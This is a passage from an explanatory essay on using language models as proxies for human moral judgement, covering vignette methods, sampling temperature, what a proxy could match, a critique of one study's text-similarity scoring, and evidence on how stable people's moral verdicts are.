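# Language models as stand-ins for human moral judgement

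## What would it mean for a model to stand in for human moral judgement?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. It can continue a question with an answer, so people can consult it in ordinary language. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked human volunteers moral questions, such as whether an act is wrong, how wrong it is, and why. Some now ask language models the same questions and treat the answers as information about people. A model used this way is called a proxy, and one run of it, counted as if it were one participant, is called a simulated respondent.

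Whether a model can stand in for human moral judgement depends on what it is supposed to reproduce. This could be a group's average opinion, the disagreement within the group, the opinions of individual members, or their reasons. A model could get one of these right and the others wrong.

### How researchers study moral judgement

Most studies start from a vignette, a short written case that respondents judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*, vignette questionnaires are a prominent method of experimental philosophy, which tests philosophical claims by collecting data, often the judgements of laypeople. One widely used set, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, consists of single-sentence scenes in which somebody does something more or less objectionable, such as a boy skipping to the front of a queue because his friend works there. In the survey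 *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, participants rated 21 of these scenes on a scale from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong").

The number a participant marks is her verdict, but a verdict can also be a choice. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, gave 132 people scenarios built on rules such as "Do your duty" and counted how many would break the rule. Sometimes researchers also want a rationale, the reasons a respondent gives for the verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that 68 looked at verdicts but only 33 asked for justifications.

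The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes several steps between the scene and the number. The participant reads the story and pictures the events, judges the people in it, reads the question, and arrives at an answer. She may then adjust that answer before marking the scale, for instance towards what she thinks the experimenter hopes to hear. So a 4 for the queue-jumper reflects her moral view, the queue she happened to imagine (forty people outside a concert, or three at a snack bar), and her sense of how harsh it is polite to be.

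Vignettes let a researcher change one feature at a time, such as whether the boy pays his friend or is ill. But Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) write in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* that the method has often focused on extreme or unusual cases such as murder and incest. They instead studied posts from a Reddit forum where users describe their own conduct and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They identified 29 types of dilemma in 369,161 posts, including broken promises and betrayed secrets. The post that best fitted the type "procedural fairness" was about skipping a line, so the boy in the queue is closer to ordinary moral life than most examples in the literature.

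### Putting a model in the respondent's place

To get a verdict from a model, a researcher writes a prompt containing the scene, the question, the scale, and usually an instruction to reply with a single number. Many studies add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a stated age, sex, country or outlook. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared models with two human samples that had judged a physician who either reports a colleague's fraud or keeps quiet. For each version of the story, they generated 200 personas with demographics similar to those of the human sample. They then gave the model each persona with the story and the rating scales, as they would give a questionnaire to a volunteer.

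A model's answer depends on how developers trained it. A model trained only to predict text, known as a base model, continues documents. Given the scene in the queue, it may produce a rating, another questionnaire item, or the opening of an argument about queues, because its training text contains all of these. Developers turn a base model into an assistant, like the familiar chatbots, through post-training, which includes training on example conversations and on people's preferences between alternative answers. A base model's answers draw on the whole mixture of writers in its training text. An assistant's answers are also shaped by what its developers rewarded, which can narrow their range.

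Chance also affects a model's answers. Before it prints a number, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how the program draws from those probabilities. At temperature 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are. At any other temperature T above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives the queue-jumper a 3 with probability 0.6, and a 2 or a 4 with probability 0.2 each, the answer 3 comes up 60% of the time at T = 1, about 82% at T = 0.5 and about 46% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it comes up every time. A researcher can therefore widen or narrow the spread of a model's answers by changing the temperature, which has no connection to how far people disagree.

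Studies differ in how many answers they collect from a model. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) took five answers per vignette from each of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the models' default temperatures. They found the five so similar that they kept only the first. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used one model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6 instead of sampling ratings from it. They took the weighted mean for this model, Gemma 4 12B, which for the odds above would be 3.0. To get free-text reasons, they sampled 100 completions per version of the story at temperature 1.

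*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compares people and models in another way. It treats the whole human sample as a single respondent and compares the share of people who choose an action with the probability that a model chooses it. These two figures describe different things. If 60 out of 100 people condemn the boy, each of the 60 may do so every time they are asked, whereas a model with a 0.6 probability of condemning him gives different answers from one run to the next.

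### Five things a proxy could match

Wu and Dreher call forecasting an average effect, reproducing an individual's judgements and capturing how judgements relate to one another "different validation problems". In an invented example, ten people rate the boy in the queue, and a researcher gives two models a persona prompt for each of the ten.

| Respondent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
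|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |

Both models match the *average verdict* perfectly, and this is the figure that published vignette sets usually supply. In the list reproduced in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for example, a professor who marks a student down out of dislike averages 3.7, and an American ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans averages 2.8. A researcher who only needs to know which scene people find worse could use either model.

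The *spread of verdicts* is how far answers to the same vignette differ. Model A always gives the most common human verdict, with no spread, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that people are unanimous about queue-jumping. Model B gives 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s in the same proportions as people do, which is called distributional agreement.

Model B nevertheless fails to stand in for *one particular person*. It gave the harshest rating to the most lenient respondent, and vice versa. A study that used it to find out who objects to favouritism would get exactly the reverse of the true answer, although every summary of the whole group would look right.

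These three targets can be ranked by strictness. A proxy that matched every person would also match the spread, and one that matched the spread would also match the average, but the reverse is not true. The other two targets fall outside this ranking.

Take the *reasons*. Imagine a Model C that reproduces all ten numbers. Respondent 8 gave a 4 because the people who had waited lost their turn. Model C also produces a 4, with the rationale that the friend abused his employer's trust. On this vignette the difference does no harm. Now the researcher changes the story so that nobody else is waiting. Respondent 8 drops to a 1, since her objection has gone, while a model whose ratings really did follow its stated rationale would stay at 4. Agreement on a verdict is thus weak evidence about the next case, unless the reasons agree too. (A model's written rationale may also be a poor guide to what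 produced its number, which makes this target the hardest to check.)

The last target is an *expert*. Some studies score a model's answers against the written opinion of an ethicist. Suppose that an ethicist thinks a small favour between friends hardly matters when the queue is short, and would give the boy a 2. Her rating differs from the average of the ten lay respondents, so a model cannot match both. Philosophers call this the difference between descriptive and prescriptive morality, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain as the difference between what people judge right in practice and what they should do. Kilov and colleagues compare it to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not be a mathematician, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying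 always makes a number larger.

The analogy is limited because arithmetic problems have agreed answers. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of their 69 papers compared models with some reference standard, ranging from crowd workers' labels to expert judgements. They object that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct verdict to score against. A second competent ethicist might well give the boy a 4, and a model's "accuracy" would then depend on which ethicist's score the researcher used.

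### Quick verdicts and considered ones

Even a single person can give more than one judgement for a model to match. Respondent 8 might answer 4 within two seconds and 2 after thinking for ten minutes. Psychologists disagree about how such spontaneous and reflective judgements are related, and two accounts have shaped the debate.

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed the social intuitionist model of moral judgement. He defines a moral intuition as a judgement that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or dislike and no awareness of any steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort. Haidt argues that intuition causes the judgement and that reasoning usually follows, when someone asks for a justification, much as a lawyer builds a case for a client. His best-known evidence is a story about a brother and sister who sleep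 together once, in secret, with contraception and without harm. Most people condemn it immediately, give reasons that the story has already ruled out, and finally insist that it is wrong although they cannot explain why. *Moral Dumbfounding*, an online guide to the evidence, notes that other researchers have reported being unable to replicate this "dumbfounding". Haidt gives reasoning more influence when people argue with one another, and he allows that private reasoning sometimes overrides an intuition, though rarely, and more often among philosophers than other people. The main objection, from Pizarro and Bloom (2003) in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, is that earlier reasoning shapes intuitions. A person who once thought hard about favouritism, for example, may now object to it without reflection. Pizarro and Bloom add that people outside the laboratory do reason about the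 moral dilemmas they face.

In Joshua Greene's dual-process account, the two kinds of thinking compete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Most approved of pulling a switch to divert it towards one person. Fewer approved of pushing somebody off a bridge to stop it, and those who did took longer to answer and showed more activity in brain areas associated with weighing up values. Greene concluded that people refuse to push because they have an emotional aversion to causing physical harm, and are willing to pull the switch because they calculate the lives saved. If he is right, reflection should make people less bound by rules against harm. But in three experiments covered by the psychology news site PsyPost, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, people told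 to think about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms than people told to rely on intuition. In *Moral judgments and intuitions*, May (2012) doubted whether findings about physical harm apply to matters such as justice, and the queue is a matter of fairness in which nobody gets hurt.

The practical difficulty arises even if both accounts are wrong. Haidt suspected that the standard interview, in which a psychologist challenges every answer, produces unnaturally reasoned judgements. So the human benchmark may change with how researchers ask the question. Researchers studying how bystanders react to the boy need the two-second verdict, while those studying what rule a community would adopt after discussion need something closer to the considered one.

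### Why researchers want proxies, and what a wrong one costs

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect. Yudkin and colleagues needed more than 1,300 participant-hours for people to label a small part of their forum posts. A model can rate thousands of vignettes in an afternoon, in every wording the researcher wants to try. Some studies would also be unsafe or impractical to run with people, such as showing detailed stories of abuse to survivors or having a whole town argue for a year. Long before language models, social scientists used simpler artificial agents to test hypotheses where real experiments were difficult or costly, as van Duijn and colleagues describe. Wu and Shi see a more modest use for language models, in which researchers get a first look at many average results before recruiting a human sample.

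The damage from a wrong proxy depends on which target it misses. A firm that consulted Model A about letting staff wave their friends through would expect mild disapproval and would not learn that one customer in ten finds the practice extremely wrong. The number of participants a study needs grows with the square of the spread in their answers, so a researcher whose pilot study uses simulated respondents with half the human spread will recruit a quarter of the people required and may miss a real effect. Wu and Dreher warn that persona prompts may also flatten or misrepresent the groups they are meant to simulate. If personas replace the members of a group, those people can't contradict the researcher's picture of them as they could in an ordinary survey.

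## What did the study that contrasted expert-like models with varied human answers measure?

In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four models, four people and a set of expert opinions. In their view, models give structured answers that fit expert norms but may miss the "diversity and spontaneity of real human judgment". They did the study as a project for a university course on AI agents and published it in May 2025.

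Du and colleagues used a text-similarity score to measure how close models come to experts. They measured how far people differ from one another only indirectly, and they did not measure how far a model's answers differ from run to run. A study needs all three measurements to support their conclusion.

### The cases and the answers

The dataset contains 196 ethical dilemmas, each with an expert's written opinion. The experiment used only 51 of them, which were published by a medical research partnership in Georgia. These cover 15 topics in research ethics, including authorship, animal use, informed consent and misconduct, so the results concern professional conduct in science rather than everyday morality. The other 145 are supplementary data from the Online Ethics Center, a web collection on engineering and science.

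In one case, which the paper prints in full, a graduate student spends months helping a postdoctoral researcher synthesise a compound. One night she stays late, tries her own hunches and succeeds. The next morning she finds the postdoc telling the head of the laboratory that he has verified the compound. When she protests, he replies that she only tinkered with obvious strategies. Who should get the credit, and how should the laboratory decide?

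The expert opinion on this case is more than a thousand words long. It lists possible grounds for credit, cites Aristotle on treating equals equally, and proposes that experienced scientists from a related field hear the dispute. It then expresses doubt that many graduate students would take the matter that far, and ends with advice to choose one's postdocs carefully.

Du and colleagues compared the models with condensed versions of the expert opinions, not the full text. Four language models separately condensed each opinion under five headings: introduction, key factors, historical and theoretical perspectives, resolution strategies, and takeaways. The prompt asked for very short sections, and the sample summary of the compound case has fewer than 120 words. A model's final score is its average similarity to the four versions.

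Four lay respondents also gave their opinions on the cases. They wrote too little to fill five sections, so Du and colleagues put everything under "key factors". A model rewrote these answers too, with instructions to "organize and extend" them to at most three times their length. The prompt included a sample answer in which a person recommends documenting the discovery in notes, separating supervision of the project from the student's breakthrough, and acknowledging the postdoc's earlier contribution. The sample rewrite turns these recommendations into a list of things to weigh, and adds the hierarchy between student and postdoc and the collaborative nature of the work, neither of which the person had mentioned.

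The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all released in 2024. They told each model that it was an expert in ethical analysis and asked for an expert opinion under the same five headings. They also included the condensed opinion on the compound case in the prompt as a sample.

### How the score works

The score combines four measures of text similarity. *Meaning similarity* uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related content. *Word-weight cosine* (TF-IDF) compares how often two texts use each word, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. *N-gram overlap* (BLEU) counts the short sequences of words the texts share. *Edit distance* (Damerau-Levenshtein) counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Du and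 colleagues convert this count into a score that is higher for closer texts.

Du and colleagues chose these four measures from more than 20 candidates, taking the best from each of four families and discarding a fifth family, which compares sets of words. To test the candidates, they generated ten answers with Gemini, ranked them by hand from best to worst, and checked how well each measure reproduced the ranking. They counted one inversion for each pair of answers that a measure put in the wrong order. For example, ordering three answers 3, 1, 2 instead of 1, 2, 3 gives two inversions, because 3 comes before both 1 and 2. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a random order would produce about 22 inversions. One rejected measure had 23, no better than chance. Of the chosen measures, edit distance and meaning similarity had one inversion each, word-weight cosine had three, and n-gram overlap had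 five.

This is a small trial. With more than 20 candidates and only ten answers from one model, some measures could do well by luck.

To set the weights, the team ranked 20 more answers, this time from Claude, and counted inversions again. They rescaled the counts so that the best measure got 0 and the worst got 1, then made each measure's weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of one minus its rescaled count. Under this rule the best measure can have at most *e*, or about 2.7, times the weight of the worst. In the final score, however, meaning similarity weighs seven times as much as edit distance, because the team also used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people state how much more important one criterion is than another. In the matrix they printed, the team rated one measure, evidently meaning similarity, as 3, 5 and 12 times as important as the other three. The large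 weight on meaning similarity therefore owes much to the team's own opinion, which is reasonable but not established by the rankings.

An invented answer shows how the parts combine:

| Measure | Weight | Value for this answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning similarity | 0.5386 | 0.7 | 0.377 |
| Word-weight cosine | 0.2299 | 0.4 | 0.092 |
| N-gram overlap | 0.1547 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Edit distance | 0.0768 | 0.2 | 0.015 |
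| Total | 1.0000 | | about 0.50 |

If the meaning similarity rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the total would go up by 0.054, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models in the study.

### What the models and the people scored

| Model | Introduction | Key factors | History and theory | Resolution | Takeaways | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
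| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Du and colleagues call such figures "accuracy", which is misleading because a score of 0.45 does not mean that a model got 45% of anything right. It is also hard to tell whether 0.45 is high or low, because the study has no second expert whose answers could show how closely experts agree on this scale. Even comparing the four condensed versions of each opinion with each other would have helped. If two summaries of the same opinion scored only 0.6, 0.45 would look rather good.

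All four models scored lowest on resolution strategies, and Du and colleagues infer that models struggle to make nuanced recommendations. The scores could also be low because a dilemma has more acceptable solutions than relevant facts. Any sensible answer to the compound case will mention originality, effort and the student's junior position, but it could recommend a committee, an ombudsman, shared credit or a frank conversation with the head of the laboratory. A model that proposed shared credit would score badly against an expert who proposed a committee, even if the model gave good reasons.

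The lay respondents can be compared only on the key-factors section. Their wording was far from the expert text, with n-gram overlap mostly below 0.2 and edit-distance scores often near the bottom of the scale. Their answers came closer to it on meaning similarity, though the models still did better, and were only slightly behind the models on word-weight cosine. The four people's scores also varied widely, which Du and colleagues took as a sign that lay moral judgement is subjective and inconsistent.

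### Do these results show that models resemble experts more than people do?

Unlike the lay respondents, the models were instructed to sound like experts, use certain headings and write to a certain length, and they were given a sample answer. Some of the resulting advantage is purely verbal. The sample sections on key factors in the models' prompt and in the prompt for condensing the expert opinions both begin "Key factors include", while the one for rewriting the lay answers begins "The primary factors include". A model that copied its sample would therefore share an opening phrase with the standard, unlike a lay answer.

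Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) suggests how much the task can matter. It re-examined *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios for which experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists of points that good reasoning should include or avoid. Zhu and Lazar objected that the experts had written checklists while the models had written free analyses, so they gave seven models the experts' task on 100 of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the experts' points in its checklists, although its free answers had scored 71%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 54% to 86%. A checklist gives a model more room to name every consideration, so the higher figures do not prove that it can weigh them well. But they do show that respondents can look much further apart than they are when their tasks differ, as they did for the lay people and models that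 Du and colleagues compared.

The rewriting creates a further problem, because neither the expert text nor the lay text in the comparison is in its original human wording. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021 and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes that went in various directions. The models made large changes in a common direction, towards a kind of text that no student had produced, and changed the essays most when they had to complete or expand the draft. If the models of 2024 behaved similarly, condensing the expert opinions brought the standard closer to model prose and raised the models' scores. If the condensing models were also the ones under test, each model was partly being compared with its own style.

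The bias is in the opposite direction for the lay answers. A model that extends four people's opinions is likely to make them more like model prose and more like each other, which could have raised the lay scores and hidden some of the real differences between the four people. The rewriting therefore makes the comparison between people and models unreliable, and it is unclear which side benefited more.

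Some of the models' training text may also have included the answers. The cases and opinions were on a public website, and NC TraCS, a research institute at the University of North Carolina, recommended the site for teaching in *Atlanta Clinical & Translational Science Institute shares case scenarios*. Du and colleagues report no check for such overlap.

### Similar words and different judgements

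Even with fair instructions and untouched texts, the score would be a poor measure of moral reasoning. "The student should get the credit" and "The postdoc should get the credit" express opposite verdicts, but they share five of their six words and three of their five two-word sequences. Three of the four measures compare only words or letters, so they would rate the two sentences as very similar.

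The Universal Sentence Encoder should do better, but sentence encoders are known to miss small changes in wording that reverse a sentence's meaning. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested 60 encoders on pairs of sentences that differed by a single word or a negation. Most of the encoders trained without labelled examples barely distinguished a sentence from its negation. Encoders trained largely on contradictory sentences did distinguish them, so the result may not apply to the encoder that Du and colleagues used. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which mainly concerns topic, and all answers to one vignette have the same topic. Zhu and Lazar, who also used an encoder to match moral considerations, had a language model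 reread the texts because similarity scores can fail to reflect moral differences.

*MoReBench* includes a check that would have helped here. For 30 cases, experts wrote reasoning of deliberately low, medium and high quality, and the checklist scores differed significantly between the levels. Other experts then wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. Du and colleagues compared their measures with their own rankings of answers, but did not test whether a well-argued answer would still score highly if its conclusion differed from the expert's.

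### Was there any measurement of spread?

Du and colleagues measured how much people's answers varied in their similarity to an expert text, which is different from how much people disagreed. Suppose one respondent gives all the credit to the student and another gives it all to the postdoc. They disagree completely, yet both could score 0.4. If two respondents both side with the student, but one writes ten words and the other sixty, their scores may differ considerably because n-gram overlap penalizes short texts. To measure moral disagreement, someone would have had to read the answers and record who gets the credit in each.

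Four people is also a very small sample. If one person in five holds a certain view, a random group of four has about a 41% chance of including nobody who holds it. Estimates of spread are uncertain too. For four values from a bell-shaped distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from roughly 0.6 to 3.7 times the observed figure. We learn more about these four respondents from their answers to 51 cases, but not how they compare with anyone else.

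On the expert side, there was no variation to observe. The Emory Center for Ethics' *Research Ethics* describes how a panel that included physicians and a lawyer discussed each case in the series and agreed on a consensus recommendation. Any disagreement among its members had disappeared before publication. Comparing four separate individuals with one agreed text makes lay people look varied and experts look united, whatever the truth about either. (Whether a single expert opinion is a sound standard at all is a matter for a later section.)

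Du and colleagues call the models' outputs "prompt-consistent" but report neither a temperature nor how much a model's answers to the same case differed between runs. They do show how each model's scores were distributed, but that distribution reflects differences between cases. They used the ten Gemini answers and twenty Claude answers only to choose and weight the measures. They also did not ask any model to answer as a layperson, or as several different laypeople. A model that gives a single expert opinion when asked for one has followed its instructions, and its answer is not evidence that it would fail to give varied lay opinions if asked.

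The contrast may still be correct. The near-identical repeated answers that Kilov and colleagues collected suggest that it is, and researchers have since compared the spread of model verdicts with that of much larger human samples. Du and colleagues asked a good question, and their cases could help answer it if researchers gave lay people, experts and models the same instructions and recorded the verdicts over many runs. Their scores are weak evidence that models match experts, and almost no evidence on whether models vary less than people.

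## How much do people's moral judgements vary, and is the variation noise?

People can answer a moral question differently because they hold different views. One person's answers can also vary from day to day, or with the wording or order of the questions. A survey that asks each respondent once can't separate these sources of variation. To do that, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again.

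Many of the studies that do this use the same decision, in which two patients need a kidney, only one kidney is available, and the respondent chooses who should get it. The patients differ in features such as age, drinking habits, number of children and years on the waiting list.

### Differences between people

People disagree about which attributes of patients should count, even before they see any cases. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had given age as an example. The counts were 18 and 5 for dependents, and 9 and 4 for a criminal record.

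The disagreement carries over into verdicts. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that, on average across 14 kidney cases, 17% of human answers went to the patient whom the majority had rejected. This share varies widely between cases. More than 90% of people usually agree when one patient is better on every feature, but the vote can be nearly even when each patient is better on some features. A good proxy's answers would therefore have to be almost unanimous in some cases and divided in others.

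### The same person, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between the two patients in each of 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' left and right positions switched and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. A participant's stability on a repeated pair was the share of times they chose the patient they picked more often overall, so someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable.

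On controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual choice between 10% and 18% of the time on average. People answering at random over ten sessions would have done so about 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second, but a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. More than 1,400 people had started the study, and those who dropped out or failed the attention checks may well have been less consistent, so the true figures could be higher.

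In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and rated it again six to eight days later, with new names for the characters. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. More than half of the participants crossed it on at least one dilemma.

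The 14% and the kidney figures measure slightly different things. A person who gives her usual answer nine times out of ten departs from it 10% of the time, but two of her answers picked at random will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). People were therefore probably no less steady about sacrificing lives than about close kidney decisions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that judgements about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

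Some participants might have changed their ratings because they had reconsidered the dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this when 241 of them returned for a third round. A reasoned change ought to last, but people who had changed their ratings between the first two rounds were more likely to change them again. Only 16% said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for only about a sixth of the changes between the first two rounds. People do not always know why they change their minds, so reasons may have played a larger part than these reports suggest.

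### How people build a rule and revise it

In 2024, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, say which features of a patient should matter, and then talk through three pairs of patients.

Most participants first simplified the problem by dropping features they thought irrelevant, usually the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, and ignoring small differences in the others. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because she was reluctant to weigh the suffering of one child against that of two. Some then ranked the remaining features. One participant compared years of life gained first, and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close. Others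 gave each patient points, with more weight for the features they cared about most.

These methods could lead to opposite choices in the same hard case. One participant felt the good and bad points cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer, while another went by years of life gained and chose the other patient. The group split 12 to 8 on that pair of patients. Most participants said assigning weights to features described their thinking well, but they could only say which features weighed more, not by how much.

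Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements. One participant had said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the operation. This differs from an unexplained change in a rating because the participant could give a reason for it. But repeatedly asking for reasons may also create some of the rules that participants state.

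People also revise their choices between sessions, although the reasons are harder to see. The 2025 study of 404 people estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature in each session. People with steady answers came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them. In another group of 153, both the answers and the estimated weights changed considerably. Small neural networks trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one, so some people are much harder to stand in for than others.

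### Order, wording and mood

People who judge the switch version of the trolley problem first tend to accept flipping the switch, and then refuse to accept pushing somebody off the bridge. People who judge the push first are more likely to treat the two cases alike. Philosophers used to reply to findings like this that the experiments had tested laypeople, and that trained philosophers might do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense".

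*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), 54% of professional philosophers gave a particular pattern of answers when the cases came in one order, and 73% when they came in the other. Among those with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

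Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later experiment, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), also tested the effect of wording, using a well-known problem that describes the results of the same public health programme either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were again no less susceptible than other academics, even philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue beforehand.

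Order effects can come from a reasonable wish to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may also condemn diverting the trolley with a switch. But the researcher chose which case came first, and the respondent would be unlikely to give that order as a reason for her view. A published human average depends on the order and wording of the cases, so a model tested as a proxy should receive the same order and wording.

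The evidence on mood is weaker. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list experiments in which tiredness, alcohol or a nasty smell affected moral judgements, but for each they also cite studies with contrary results. They did not record their own participants' moods, so they could not say how many ratings changed for such reasons.

### Declining to choose

All these figures depend on which answers the researcher allows. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30%).

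People who chose to flip a coin often seem to have preferred one of the patients. If they had no preference, making them choose would have split their votes evenly, and the less popular patients would have received about 23% of the votes in the group that had to choose. They received 17%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly seven in ten of the coin flips came from people who leaned towards the more popular patient. McElfresh and colleagues give an example in which one patient has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Most people prefer to flip a coin when that is allowed, but when they must choose, they overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker.

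People may decline to choose which of two patients gets a kidney because the patients seem too similar, because both deserve it, or because each is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues wrote a formula for each kind of indecision. Each formula scores every possible response and makes its probability proportional to *e* raised to that score. In the formula for similar patients, the score for picking a patient is *d*, the amount by which the respondent thinks her the better candidate. The score for picking the other patient is −*d*, and the score for flipping a coin is fixed. If the coin flip's score is 1 and *d* is 0.2, the respondent will flip the coin 57% of the time, pick the patient she slightly prefers 26% of the time and pick the other 17% of the time. If *d* is 2, these figures become 27%, 72% and 1%. A person whose values never change can therefore give three different answers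 to the same close case.

In a second experiment, 106 participants used the coin at least once in 40 comparisons. The formula for similar patients predicted the answers of 29 of them best, and the one for two deserving patients did best for 22. A neural network with no theory of indecision was the best predictor for another 30. The researchers had only 20 answers per person with which to fit each formula, so the exact counts mean little, but they do suggest that people reach for the coin for different reasons. (Language models offered the same coin rarely take it, as a later section describes.)

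### Quick answers and answers without reasons

A researcher can study spontaneity concretely by timing an answer, imposing a delay, or asking for a reason and seeing whether it survives a challenge.

Response speed is a poor guide to stability. In the study of 404 people, slower answers went with slightly less stability, probably because hard cases take longer. Yet the 153 people whose answers and weights both changed were quicker than another group with unstable answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave their participants three tests of reflective thinking, and none strongly predicted whose verdicts would change. The experiments mentioned earlier, in which people who thought about reasons became more sensitive to moral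 norms, show that reflection can alter a verdict, but not that the new verdict will be more stable.

The extreme case is moral dumbfounding, which Haidt reported in response to his story of the brother and sister. Sceptics object that many people who seem unable to justify their judgement do have a good reason, but the experimenter refuses to accept it. A participant may not believe the story's stipulation that nobody comes to harm, and may think that the secret will eventually hurt the pair. She then looks dumbfounded only because the experimenter has ruled out her objection. Researchers can test this by asking participants whether they believe the stipulation and counting only those who do.

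The dispute matters when a language model stands in for people, because a model asked for reasons will nearly always give some. If some people really have no reasons for their judgement, a model that supplies them misrepresents those people, even when its verdict matches theirs. The kidney interviews suggest a milder version of this problem, since people who could give reasons for a choice often could not state the rule behind it.

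### Splitting the spread

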